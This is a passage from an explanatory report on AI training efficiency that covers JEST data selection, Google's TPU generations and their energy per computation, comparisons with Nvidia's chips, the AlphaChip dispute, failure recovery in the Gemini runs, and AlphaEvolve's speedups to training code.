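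All this applies to developers who can see the teacher's probabilities. Outsiders usually have to train on the text a model writes, and the disputes over distilling rivals' models are about this practice.

### Selecting the data

Data selection can reduce training compute, because a model that learns more from each example needs fewer of them. However, it is hard to know which examples are useful before training on them. Choosing those with the highest loss works badly on web data, because many of these are noise, such as a photo with an unrelated caption.

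In *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning*, Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind solved this with a second model. Their method, JEST, compares the loss of the *learner*, the model in training, with that of a *reference model* that has already trained on a small set of carefully chosen data:

score = learner's loss − reference model's loss

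An example scores high when the learner does badly on it and the reference model does well, which suggests that the learner could learn it. An example that both models do well on scores low because the learner has little left to gain from it. One that both do badly on also scores low, since it is probably noise.

Evans and colleagues applied this to models that match images with captions. These models learn by picking out each image's caption from all those in the batch, so an example is more useful when the batch contains others that are easy to confuse with it. Their method, JEST, therefore scores examples together. It starts with about 164,000 image–caption pairs and builds a batch of about 33,000 in 16 steps, each time favoring pairs that score well alongside those already in the batch.

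The method needs up to 13 times fewer training steps and 10 times less compute than SigLIP, a leading Google model, but the two figures come from different versions. The version with 13 times fewer steps scores five examples for each one it keeps. Each step therefore takes 2.3 times as much compute, and total compute falls by a factor of only about 5.6. The tenfold reduction comes from Flexi-JEST, which scores images at low resolution and also uses low resolution for half of the images it trains on. Scoring then adds only about 10% to the compute for each step.

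| Model | Examples | Compute | ImageNet accuracy | Finding the caption | Finding the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 40 billion | 100% | 76.7% | 65.2% | 47.4% |
| JEST++ | 4 billion | 23% | 76.9% | 70.3% | 53.3% |
| Flexi-JEST++ | 4 billion | 11% | 75.8% | 68.0% | 51.2% |
| Reference model | 5 billion | about 13% | 67.1% | 74.2% | 56.8% |

The plus signs mark the versions with a larger reference dataset. The published compute figures leave out the training of the reference model, which was trained on 5 billion examples. Including it raises Flexi-JEST++ from 11% to about 24% of SigLIP's compute, so the saving is about fourfold for a single run. As with a distillation teacher, this extra compute matters less if several runs share the same reference model.

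The reference model is also much better than SigLIP at matching captions and images but much worse at recognising objects in ImageNet. The models trained with its help improved mostly on captions, and Flexi-JEST++ did slightly worse than SigLIP on ImageNet. Part of the gain may therefore come from steering training towards data that helps on the caption tests. Still, JEST++ did about as well as SigLIP on ImageNet with a tenth of the examples, and it did better than both SigLIP and the reference model on average across eight tests.

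Data selection can also replace distillation in models of this kind. *Active Data Curation Effectively Distills Large-Scale Multimodal Models* (2024) compares a similar selection method with standard distillation and finds that selection produces better small models in training runs of up to 13 billion examples.

None of this shows that JEST would cut the compute needed to train a frontier language model tenfold. Evans and colleagues trained on 256 TPU v5e chips, while Google DeepMind used 10,240 newer chips for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. A language model's loss for predicting the next token also doesn't depend on which other texts are in the batch, so scoring examples together loses its main advantage. The comparison between learner and reference model would still work, but Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a test of it at frontier scale. Its report on Gemini 2.5 mentions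 new methods for filtering the training data and removing duplicates, but doesn't name JEST or give the amount of compute saved.

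## Google's TPU chips and the computation done per joule

Sparse models, distillation and data selection reduce the number of operations in a training run. The energy each operation takes depends largely on the chip. Google announced its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in May 2016. It could only run trained models. Jouppi and colleagues put its performance per watt at 30 times that of the GPUs of the time and 80 times that of CPUs. TPU v2 followed a year later and could also train models.

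### Why a specialised chip uses less energy

Moving a number usually takes more energy than calculating with it. *Computing's Energy Problem* (2014), by Mark Horowitz of Stanford University, gives widely used estimates for a manufacturing process that is now old. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers took about one picojoule, a trillionth of a joule. Reading 64 bits from memory outside the chip took 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, so fetching a single 16-bit number took several hundred times as much energy as a multiplication. The memory in today's accelerators is right beside the processor and needs less energy per bit, but arithmetic now takes less energy too.

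A chip can therefore save energy by using each number many times after fetching it. TPUs do this with a *systolic array*, a grid of simple cells that each multiply and add. Each cell holds one of the model's parameters. The inputs enter on the left and move one cell to the right at every tick of the chip's clock. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its parameter, adds the product to a partial sum arriving from the cell above, and passes the new sum down. The finished sums leave at the bottom.

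The array in TPU v2 had 128 rows and 128 columns, so it did 16,384 multiplications and as many additions per clock cycle. If the chip fetched both numbers separately for every multiplication, it would need 32,768 reads per cycle. Instead, only 128 new inputs enter the array and 128 sums leave it. Google's Ironwood chip, from 2025, has arrays with 256 rows and 256 columns for 16-bit numbers. Each does four times as much arithmetic per cycle as the TPU v2 array, with only twice as much data entering and leaving. However, a larger array is harder to fill, and a matrix too small to fill it leaves some cells idle.

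Ironwood can do 2,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but its main memory delivers only 7.3 trillion bytes per second, or 3.65 trillion 16-bit numbers. To keep the chip busy, each number it fetches has to be used in about 632 operations. Each parameter is used in two operations per token in the forward pass, so the chip needs to process at least 316 tokens for every parameter it fetches. Pre-training does this easily because its batches contain millions of tokens. Text generation often processes fewer than that because it produces one new token at a time for each user or attempt.

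Jouppi and colleagues report that the block diagram of TPU v2 still describes every training TPU through Ironwood. Sceptics thought such a specialised chip would soon be obsolete. Designing, manufacturing and deploying an accelerator takes two to three years, and the popular kinds of neural network can change in that time. Simple layered networks made up 61% of Google's AI workload in 2016, while Transformers made up 74% in 2026. The design still suited the new workload because both kinds of network consist mainly of matrix multiplications.

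### Narrower number formats

A chip can also save energy by using fewer bits for each number, which reduces the data it moves and simplifies the multiplications.

A floating-point number has a sign, a fraction and an exponent, like 1.5 × 10^3 in scientific notation. The exponent determines how large or small a number can be, and the fraction determines how precise it is. The standard 16-bit format, FP16, has 5 bits for the exponent and 10 for the fraction. For TPU v2, Google introduced BF16, which has 8 bits for the exponent and 7 for the fraction. BF16 has about the same range as 32-bit numbers, so the very small corrections that occur in training don't get rounded to zero.

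Between 256 and 512, BF16 can represent only even numbers, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256. A sum of thousands of small products kept in BF16 would quickly stop growing, so TPUs multiply in BF16 but add the products in 32 bits.

The size of a multiplier circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of significant bits, just as the work of long multiplication on paper grows with the square of the number of digits. BF16 has 8 significant bits, counting one that is always 1 and needs no storage, so multiplying two BF16 numbers takes 64 one-bit multiplications. FP16 has 11 significant bits and takes 121, while the 32-bit format has 24 and takes 576. By this count, a BF16 multiplier needs about a ninth of the circuitry of a 32-bit one.

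Ironwood added support for 8-bit numbers (FP8), which double its peak speed to 4,614 trillion operations per second. TPU 8t, the training chip that Google announced in April 2026, added support for 4-bit numbers (FP4). FP4 doubles the speed of the matrix units again and reduces energy-intensive data movement, according to *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). Four bits allow only 16 combinations, so software usually gives each small group of numbers a shared scale factor. Gupta and Mugazambi write that large models stay accurate at this precision, but they give no test results.

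Narrower number formats reduce the energy used per operation, but not the number of operations. A training run of 10^26 FLOP still takes 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic, though each is less precise. Comparing chips by operations per joule can therefore overstate a new chip's efficiency gain if it uses a narrower format than the old one.

### Five generations of training TPUs

Most of this table comes from Jouppi and colleagues. The last row and the operations per fetched number are calculated from their figures.

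| | v2 (2017) | v3 (2018) | v4 (2021) | v5p (2023) | Ironwood (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per pod | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,960 | 9,216 |
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 46 | 123 | 275 | 459 | 2,307 |
| Peak 8-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | – | – | – | 459 | 4,614 |
| Memory (GB) | 16 | 32 | 32 | 96 | 192 |
| Memory speed (GB/s) | 700 | 900 | 1,200 | 2,765 | 7,300 |
| Operations per 16-bit number fetched, to stay busy | 131 | 273 | 458 | 332 | 632 |
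| Peak speed per rated watt, relative to v2 | 1 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 29.3 |
| The same, at 16 bits throughout | 1 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 14.7 |

The table leaves out Trillium, the sixth generation, because it was mainly for running finished models. Pods have grown 36-fold, which lets more chips work on one model over the fast network but doesn't make each chip more efficient.

The 29.3-fold gain in performance per watt comes from comparing Ironwood's 8-bit speed with TPU v2's 16-bit speed. With both chips at 16 bits, the gain is 14.7-fold. Ironwood's improvement over TPU v5p is 5.6-fold by the published figures but 2.8-fold at 16 bits. Developers get the larger gains only if they train in 8 bits.

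The rated power of the pods confirms the gain in computation per joule. An Ironwood pod is rated at 123 times the power of a v2 pod and has 36 times as many chips, so the power per chip rose about 3.4-fold. Each chip's 16-bit speed rose 50-fold, so its computation per joule rose about 14.7-fold (50 ÷ 3.4).

A 14.7-fold gain over eight years is 40% a year, the same rate Epoch AI found for leading AI chips in general. The published 29.3-fold figure would be 53% a year. Progress was very uneven. TPU v4 was 2.7 times as efficient as v3, but v5p was only 6% more efficient than v4.

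These figures are all peak speed divided by rated power, and chips in real training runs reach neither. Between v2 and Ironwood, memory speed rose only about tenfold while 16-bit arithmetic sped up 50-fold, so Ironwood has to reuse each number it loads from memory almost five times as often as v2 to reach its peak speed. If software can't achieve this, the real improvement in computation per joule is smaller than the calculated one.

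### Measured efficiency and compute carbon intensity

Google has published measured data for the last three chips in the table, in the form of emissions. *Compute carbon intensity*, or CCI, is the amount of greenhouse gas emitted per useful floating-point operation, which Google gives in grams of CO2 equivalent per 10^18 FLOP. It has two parts:

total CCI = operational CCI + embodied CCI

operational CCI = emissions per unit of electricity ÷ measured performance per watt

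Operational CCI covers the electricity a chip uses, and embodied CCI covers the emissions from making the hardware, spread over an assumed six-year lifetime. A chip that took more energy to manufacture can still have a lower embodied CCI if it performs enough computation during those years.

Operational emissions also depend on how Google accounts for its electricity. The *location-based* method uses the mix of power plants on the local grid. The *market-based* method credits Google for the carbon-free electricity it buys, even if the data centre sometimes draws power from gas plants. Under the location-based method, the operational CCI is 793 grams for TPU v4, 712 for v5p and 195 for Ironwood. The ratios between the chips are the same under both methods, which suggests that Google used the same figure for emissions per unit of electricity for each chip, and that the differences between chips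 come from measured performance per watt.

On this evidence, Ironwood did about 3.7 times as much useful computation per joule as v5p. That is well below the 5.6-fold gain in the published peak figures but above the 2.8-fold gain at 16 bits. It might exceed the 16-bit gain because Google ran some of the work in 8 bits or because Ironwood got closer to its peak speed than v5p did. Jouppi and colleagues don't separate these effects. The measured efficiency of TPU v5p was 1.1 times that of v4, close to the 6% improvement in the published figures.

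Location-based CCI also allows a rough estimate of energy. At 400 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, about the American average, Ironwood's 195 grams per 10^18 FLOP corresponds to 0.49 kilowatt-hours. A frontier training run of 10^26 FLOP would then use about 49 GWh on Ironwood and 178 GWh on v5p. Google's electricity may be cleaner or dirtier than this average, which would change both estimates by the same proportion. A well-tuned training run may also use less energy per FLOP than the mix of work Google measured.

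Jouppi and colleagues show how to use CCI with the example of GPT-3, whose training took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. The total market-based CCI of TPU v5p is 265 grams:

3.14 × 10^23 FLOP × 265 g ÷ 10^18 FLOP ≈ 83 million g = 83 tonnes

The paper gives the result as 83 million tonnes, which is a million times too high, apparently because of a mistake in converting grams. Dividing that figure by the 1.29 GWh that OpenAI measured for GPT-3 reveals the error, because it gives about 64 tonnes of CO2 per kilowatt-hour.

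The correct figure of 83 tonnes still depends on Google's credit for clean electricity. Manufacturing accounts for about 66 of the 265 grams, and electricity for the rest. Adding those 66 grams to the location-based figure of 712 grams, which excludes that credit, gives 778 grams per 10^18 FLOP, or about 240 tonnes for the same training. Anyone comparing Google's figure with another company's has to check which method each company used.

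### The eighth generation

Google split its eighth-generation TPU into two chips, TPU 8t for large-scale pre-training and TPU 8i for serving models and generating text during reinforcement learning. Vahdat reports in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both deliver up to twice the performance per watt of Ironwood. Neither Google announcement gives the workload or number format behind this figure.

A pod of 9,600 TPU 8t chips has a peak speed of 121 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which Vahdat describes as nearly three times that of the previous generation, Ironwood. The TPU 8t figure is for 4-bit arithmetic, since it equals 9,600 times each chip's 4-bit peak of 12.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s, while Ironwood's 42.5 × 10^18 is for 8-bit arithmetic. If TPU 8t runs at half speed in 8 bits, as Gupta and Mugazambi's description of FP4 implies, its pod is about 1.4 times as fast as Ironwood's at equal precision. If the claim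 about performance per watt also compares 4-bit with 8-bit arithmetic, most of that gain would come from the narrower format too.

Other changes save energy by reducing waiting or the movement of data. TPU 8t's main memory is slower than Ironwood's, at 6,528 GB/s compared with 7,300 GB/s, and the chip uses 4-bit numbers to compensate. It can do more of the calculations that accompany a matrix multiplication, such as converting numbers between formats, while the multiplication is running. Data can also move straight from storage or the network into the TPU's memory without passing through the host processor.

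TPU 8i has 384 MB of fast on-chip memory, three times as much as Ironwood. More of the *KV cache*, the intermediate results a model stores for the text so far, can therefore stay on the chip instead of moving to and from main memory. Google also rearranged the network between chips, so data in a group of 1,024 needs at most seven hops to reach another chip, down from 16. This helps mixture-of-experts models, which send tokens to experts on other chips. Reinforcement learning could benefit the most, because most of its work is generation.

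Google added two TPU variants in November 2026, bringing that year's new TPU systems to four, according to *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026). TPU 8tx has the same architecture as 8t but uses AMD host processors and has a secure area that isolates sensitive data and models. *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026) describes it as a chip for confidential inference, for customers such as governments and regulated companies. It therefore adds security rather than improving training efficiency. TPU 8i Max doubles the computing power and memory of 8i and fits twice as much silicon into the same rack space.

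### Google DeepMind's part in the design

Google's hardware engineers need to know what models will look like when a new TPU enters service, two or three years after they design it. Google DeepMind can tell them because it develops those models. Vahdat writes that Google designed both eighth-generation chips in partnership with the laboratory, and gives examples of features based on its models' needs. Engineers sized the fast memory in TPU 8i for the KV cache of reasoning models and designed the chip's network around the communication these models require. They based the bandwidth of the network between pods on how developers split up the training of trillion-parameter models.

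Jouppi and colleagues see another advantage in having both groups at one company. Google can adapt its models to a new chip before the chip is released, whereas outside developers can start only afterwards, so Google can reach good utilisation sooner. This argument is plausible, but Google hasn't published a comparison showing how much energy the collaboration saves. It also hasn't said in its announcements which decisions came from Google DeepMind and which from the hardware engineers.

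### Comparing TPUs with Nvidia's chips

MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons, is the best-known public comparison of training hardware. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, it measures how fast a system can train a model to a target quality. Unlike a data sheet, it tests the whole system, including memory, network and software, on real training.

Measured training speeds can differ greatly from peak speeds. In the November 2024 round, Google submitted results for Trillium, which it had advertised as 4.7 times as fast as TPU v5e. Because v5e is a smaller chip with roughly half the peak speed of v5p, Trillium should have been more than twice as fast as v5p. But xpu.pub (2024) found that it was only 8% faster with 2,048 chips training GPT-3.

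Version 6.1, published in November 2026, was the first round to include Nvidia's Vera Rubin system. NVIDIA (2026) reports that Vera Rubin was 1.4 to 2 times as fast per GPU as the previous system, GB300, depending on the model. The largest gain was on DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. Vera Rubin reached the target quality in 4.14 minutes and GB300 in 8.03, each using 1,024 GPUs.

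Google (2026) published ten results in the same round, some on Ironwood and others on Nvidia chips that it rents to customers. Nvidia's systems were fastest on all seven benchmarks. But speed depends partly on how many chips a company uses, and Nvidia set its DeepSeek-V3 record with 10,240 GPUs. A fair comparison of the chips would need results from equal numbers of them on the same model, and a comparison of efficiency would also need measurements of the power they used.

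The main MLPerf Training results don't include energy, though companies can also submit power measurements. Blocks and Files' *AI processing speeds continue to improve in MLPerf Training* quotes the head of MLPerf welcoming Dell's first power measurements in the November 2024 round. Nvidia's account of its version 6.1 results compares only speed.

Speed is a poor measure of energy efficiency because a faster chip may also draw more power. In Nvidia's results for MLPerf Endpoints, a separate benchmark for serving, a Vera Rubin system with 32 GPUs operated at 101 kilowatts and a GB300 system with 48 GPUs at 60 (Koparkar, 2026, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*). That is 3.2 kilowatts per GPU for Vera Rubin and 1.25 for GB300, a ratio of about 2.5. If the ratio were the same in training, Vera Rubin would need about 30% more energy than GB300 to train DeepSeek-V3,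 despite finishing in half the time. The ratio is probably lower in training, because the Vera Rubin system was handling 1,024 requests at once and the GB300 system only 48, but the training results alone don't show which system uses less energy.

In serving, Vera Rubin generated about 410 tokens per second per kilowatt, compared with 37 for GB300, at a similar response speed for each user. The Vera Rubin result was still provisional.

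Independent tests of Ironwood also measure serving. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026), by the semiconductor research company SemiAnalysis, found that Ironwood delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips. A Chinese report on the test, 卜's *SemiAnalysis：谷歌TPU杀入英伟达腹地，Ironwood每美元性能最高领先B200 50%*, shows that most of this advantage came from Ironwood's lower price. At one response speed, each Ironwood chip produced 9,364 tokens per second, only about 5% more than either Nvidia chip. All the chips used 8-bit arithmetic in this comparison. Nvidia's chips kept an advantage in 4-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood doesn't support natively.

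The available figures allow only a rough comparison of the energy TPUs and Nvidia chips use in training. Training Llama 3.1 405B on Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, took an estimated 0.9 to 1.0 kilowatt-hours per 10^18 FLOP for the whole site. The figures derived from Google's emissions data are 1.8 for TPU v5p and 0.5 for Ironwood. The H100 figure describes a single well-tuned run, while the TPU figures describe Google's own mix of work, so they don't show that the H100 is more efficient than v5p. Ironwood is also three years newer than the H100. Whether TPUs use less energy than Nvidia chips of the same age for the same training remains an open question.

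### AlphaChip and the dispute over it

Google has also used AI to design parts of its TPUs. A chip consists of many blocks, each containing many small logic cells and large components, such as memories, called *macros*. Engineers have to decide where the macros go. Signals travel faster and use less energy in shorter wires, but the components need enough space between them for the wires.

*A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) treats chip layout as a kind of board game. A neural network places the macros on a grid one at a time, and conventional software then adds the small cells. The finished layout is scored on the estimated length of the wires and on how crowded the wires and components are. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network to make high-scoring layouts more likely. The network can also practise on other chip blocks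 first, which should help it with new ones. The paper reports that the method took less than six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers, who could need months.

Most of the researchers worked at Google Brain, which became part of Google DeepMind two years later. In 2024 Google DeepMind named the method AlphaChip and reported that Google had used it for TPU v5e, v5p and Trillium, and that its layouts had wires a few percent shorter than those by human experts. Even if that report is accurate, better placement can explain only a small part of the improvement in TPUs. Shorter wires save energy only on the signals that travel through them, whereas Ironwood is on paper 2.8 times as efficient as v5p at equal precision.

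Other chip designers doubted that the method was better than existing ones. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) compared it with commercial software and with *simulated annealing*, a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps the ones that improve it. These alternatives often produced better layouts. Google had released only part of its code, so the researchers, at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the rest. Google's code also used initial positions calculated by a commercial program, and the results got worse without them. Andrew Kahng, one of the researchers, had praised the original work in a commentary that *Nature* later withdrew.

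Igor Markov argued in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) that the *Nature* paper left out data and details needed to check its claims, and that its comparisons with human engineers and older methods were too weak. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software and so had an interest in the outcome.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They objected mainly that Cheng's team had not pre-trained the network on other blocks, a step the *Nature* paper had presented as central to the method. They also said the team had used much less computing power, stopped training too early and tested the method on circuits for older manufacturing processes. They explained that the software used the initial positions only to group the small cells, not to place the macros. However, Cheng's team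 had a reason to skip pre-training, since Google had stated in its documentation for the code that training from scratch gave comparable or better results. *Nature* reviewed the original paper, let it stand and published an addendum in September 2024.

Google's use of AlphaChip in several generations of TPU is good evidence that AlphaChip's layouts are fit for production, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning does better than a well-tuned older method given the same time and computing power. The best test would be to run both methods on the same TPU blocks, but only Google can do this because the designs are confidential.

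## Losses from failures, idle chips and cooling

Even an efficient chip wastes electricity when it sits idle because another chip has failed or when it repeats lost work, and cooling it uses additional electricity. The energy formula accounts for these losses through goodput, utilisation and PUE. Google's engineers have worked on all three, and DeepMind has contributed software that speeds up training code and controls cooling equipment.

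### Why one failure stops the whole run

If a chip fails during data-parallel training, its group can't deliver an update, and the other groups can't begin the next step without the average of all the updates. The whole run then usually restarts from a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model's state that the software regularly saves to storage. All the chips load the checkpoint and repeat the steps they had done since it was saved. Each failure wastes the time taken to restart and repeat those steps.

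Larger clusters fail more often. If chips fail independently and at the same rate:

cluster failure interval = chip failure interval ÷ number of chips

Meta has published failure rates for its own clusters. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in a job with about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, that is one interruption per GPU every 3,480 days, or nine and a half years. For 100,000 GPUs, the formula gives:

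3,480 days ÷ 100,000 ≈ 0.035 days ≈ 50 minutes

At that scale, Meta puts the interval at only 18 minutes. The formula overestimates it, perhaps because a cluster spread over several buildings needs more network equipment for each chip. Most interruptions start outside the chip's arithmetic circuits. In the 32,000-GPU job, the memory attached to the GPUs caused 23% of interruptions, storage drives and other devices on the servers' internal connections caused 18%, and faulty GPU computation caused 7%.

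Restarts also take longer in a larger cluster. Finding replacement machines can take five minutes unless the operator keeps some in reserve. Setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart can take several minutes, while a normal step takes about 20 seconds. In total, a restart takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44%. The same method achieved 95–97% with 32,000 GPUs.

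Waiting for restarts increases a run's energy use by a smaller proportion than its duration, because servers draw less power while they wait. If servers idled at 1.8 kilowatts through every restart and trained at 7.8, like the H100 server that Newkirk and colleagues measured, a run with 44% effective training time would take 2.25 times as long as one without failures but use only about 29% more energy. Dividing by goodput, as the energy formula does, would overestimate the energy in this case. Repeated steps run at full power, so they increase energy use in proportion to the time they add.

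Meta's solution was to let the other groups of GPUs keep training while the failed group restarts. According to Salpekar and colleagues, this cuts the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raises effective training time to 80%. Steps without the missing group use less data, but this did not significantly affect the model's quality in tests with 256 GPUs.

### How the Gemini runs kept going

Google trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra on TPU v4 pods in several data centres. Google's *Gemini* (2023) reports that goodput, the share of time spent on useful new steps, rose from 85% to 97% for its largest training job. Google achieved this mainly by changing how it recovers from failures. Each group of chips already holds a full copy of the model's state in memory, so the software can copy it from an intact group instead of loading a checkpoint from storage. If the chips had drawn full power throughout, the higher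 goodput would have reduced the energy for the same training by about 12%. The real saving was probably smaller, because the chips spent some of the lost time waiting.

Hardware failures interrupted the training of Gemini 2.5 several times an hour. Each would have stopped the run for 10 minutes or more while the system found healthy machines, so Google made the run *elastic*. When a machine fails, the software removes its *slice*, the block of chips it belongs to, and continues with the rest. This takes tens of seconds, and training then runs at about 97% of its normal speed until the slice is back.

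The chips spent 93.4% of the time computing, according to *Gemini 2.5*. About half of the remaining 6.6% was spent reconfiguring the run, and the other half on rare cases where reconfiguration failed. Reconfiguring took about two minutes per hour, enough to handle four failures at 30 seconds each. At 10 minutes each, four failures would take 40 minutes of every hour.

The 93.4% isn't quite comparable with the 97% for Gemini 1.0, because it includes repeated work. About 4.5% of the steps that the chips computed were replays or rollbacks while engineers debugged the model. Leaving these out, as the Gemini 1.0 figure does, gives:

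93.4% × 95.5% ≈ 89%

Goodput therefore fell by more than the published figures show. But the Gemini 2.5 run was larger, and debugging a model differs from recovering after a hardware failure.

### Silent data corruption

A defective chip sometimes keeps running but returns a wrong number, an error engineers call *silent data corruption*. Averaging the updates then spreads the error to every copy of the model, and the developer may have to discard hours of training. At the scale of Gemini 1.0, Google expected such errors to affect training every week or two.

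Google finds them by making training *deterministic*, so that healthy chips given the same inputs always produce exactly the same results. If a step's metrics look suspicious, the software immediately repeats the step and compares *checksums*, short numbers calculated from each chip's intermediate results. A mismatch shows which chip made the error. Finding the faulty machine could take many hours in earlier large runs, but it took a few minutes for Gemini 2.5.

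Google repeated about 0.25% of the steps in the Gemini 2.5 run, and 6% of these repeats revealed real corruption, or about one in 6,700 of all steps. The other 94% of repeats were false alarms, but they used little compute compared with rolling back a long stretch of training. The method can still miss errors too small to make the metrics look suspicious.

Meta's experience suggests how much time this saves. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers to seven servers, but the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 of the model's two trillion parameters had suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

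Google has since moved some of the checking into the chip. Jouppi and colleagues describe two checks added to Ironwood. One runs test patterns through the matrix units, both in the factory and in the data centre. The other repeats a random sample of other calculations when part of the processor would be idle, so it doesn't slow training. The second check has found defective chips that had passed every other test.

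### The Pathways controller and the optical switches

Both the elastic recovery and the repeated steps rely on Google's Pathways software. Pathways has a single *controller*, one Python program that directs all the chips and can access the state of the whole run. In many other training systems, each machine runs its own copy of the training program. The Pathways controller can identify a slow or faulty machine by comparing it with the others, and then reassign the work. According to *Gemini 2.5*, this design makes both techniques relatively simple to implement.

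TPUs pass data directly to their neighbours in a three-dimensional grid whose opposite edges are connected. If the cables are fixed, a broken machine leaves a hole in the grid, and a job has to run on a complete block of working TPUs elsewhere.

Since TPU v4, Google has built its pods from racks of 64 chips, called cubes because the chips form a 4 × 4 × 4 grid. Electrical cables connect the chips inside a cube. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 optical links to other cubes, and these 96 links run to 48 switches. Tiny mirrors inside each switch reflect light from one fibre into another. Google can tilt the mirrors to replace a broken cube with a spare from anywhere in the pod, without anyone moving cables. In TPU v4, rearranging the cubes takes about ten seconds.

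A short calculation shows why this matters. A job on 2,048 chips needs 512 host computers, because each host serves four TPUs. If every host works 99.9% of the time, the chance that all 512 are working at a given moment is:

0.999^512 ≈ 60%

An Ironwood pod has 144 cubes with 16 hosts each, so at the same reliability about two cubes would be out of service on average. Four jobs of 2,048 chips each use 128 cubes, which leaves 16 spare. Jouppi and colleagues write that without optical switches, hosts would have to be available more than 99.9% of the time for high goodput.

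The spare cubes make up 11% of the pod and draw power even when idle. A job's goodput doesn't include them, so even a high goodput can leave out some of the hardware and power used for reliability. Operators can limit this overhead by running smaller jobs on the spares. Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo also reduces the need for waiting, because it doesn't require every group of chips to stay in step.

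### AlphaEvolve: using Gemini to speed up its own training

Chips also lose time when nothing is broken, because the software doesn't divide the work well. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini models to improve computer programs. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an automatic test that scores each version. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

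1. It selects earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt together with their scores.
2. A Gemini model proposes changes to the code.
3. The automatic test runs the new program and scores it, starting with small tests that weed out obvious failures.
4. The database stores the result, and later prompts draw on the best programs as well as some unusual ones, so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early.

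*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) used the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many proposals and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro to add occasional better ones. Mistaken proposals do little harm because they fail the test or get a low score. The method only works where a computer can measure success, but speed is easy to measure.

Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve programs including a *kernel*, a small routine for a core operation, that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The matrices are too large for the chip's fastest memory, so the kernel divides them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the matrices' shapes and details of the chip. Engineers had written a rule for choosing the size, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule by timing candidates on real TPUs. The researchers collected matrix shapes from actual use, gave AlphaEvolve half of them and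 kept the other half for the final test.

The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. The kernel must therefore have taken up only about 5% of the training time, and no speedup could have saved more than that. The search took days, whereas engineers had needed months for this kind of tuning.

For a run that draws 100 MW for 100 days, the saving would be:

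100 MW × 2,400 hours × 1% = 2.4 GWh

This is roughly one day of the run's electricity, and nearly twice the energy used to train GPT-3. The electricity costs about $130,000 at Houston prices, whereas renting the roughly 76,000 H100s that a site this size could power would cost $4.4 million for the day. The main benefit is therefore the extra day of computing.

### The 0.7% of computing capacity that AlphaEvolve recovered

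AlphaEvolve also improved the way Google assigns jobs to machines. A machine can run out of memory while many of its processor cores are still free, and then nobody can use those cores. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines that could take a job:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 4 cores and 16 GB. A machine with 8 cores and 32 GB free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. One with 40 cores and 20 GB free has c = 0.1 and m = 0.8, and scores about −9. The formula ranks the first machine higher because the second would have 36 free cores but only 4 GB of free memory after taking the job.

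Novikov and colleagues tested the formula in a simulator on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not used, and Google then introduced it across its data centres. Later measurements confirmed that it recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. The formula had been in use for over a year when Google DeepMind published *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

Google uses the 0.7% of capacity that the formula recovers for other jobs instead of switching it off, so it needs fewer new machines. The energy of a Gemini run does not fall by 0.7% as a result, partly because the formula balances processors and memory in ordinary servers, whereas training depends on accelerators.

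The other results from 2025 had less effect on training. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in the TPU's matrix unit, but conventional design software independently found the same improvement. AlphaEvolve also made an attention kernel 32% faster for a model that Google serves to users on GPUs.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing TPUs. The system had taken two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. It had also reduced the extra writes to storage in Google's Spanner database by 20%. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, which suggests that less optimised code leaves more room for improvement than Gemini's did. The update reports no new saving for Gemini's training, so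 the published figure is still 1%.

### DeepMind's control of cooling

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. In a typical system, pumps circulate water that carries the heat away, and cooling towers or *chillers*, which work like large refrigerators, cool the water again. Running one piece of equipment harder can let another run less, and the best combination changes with the weather and the amount of computing.

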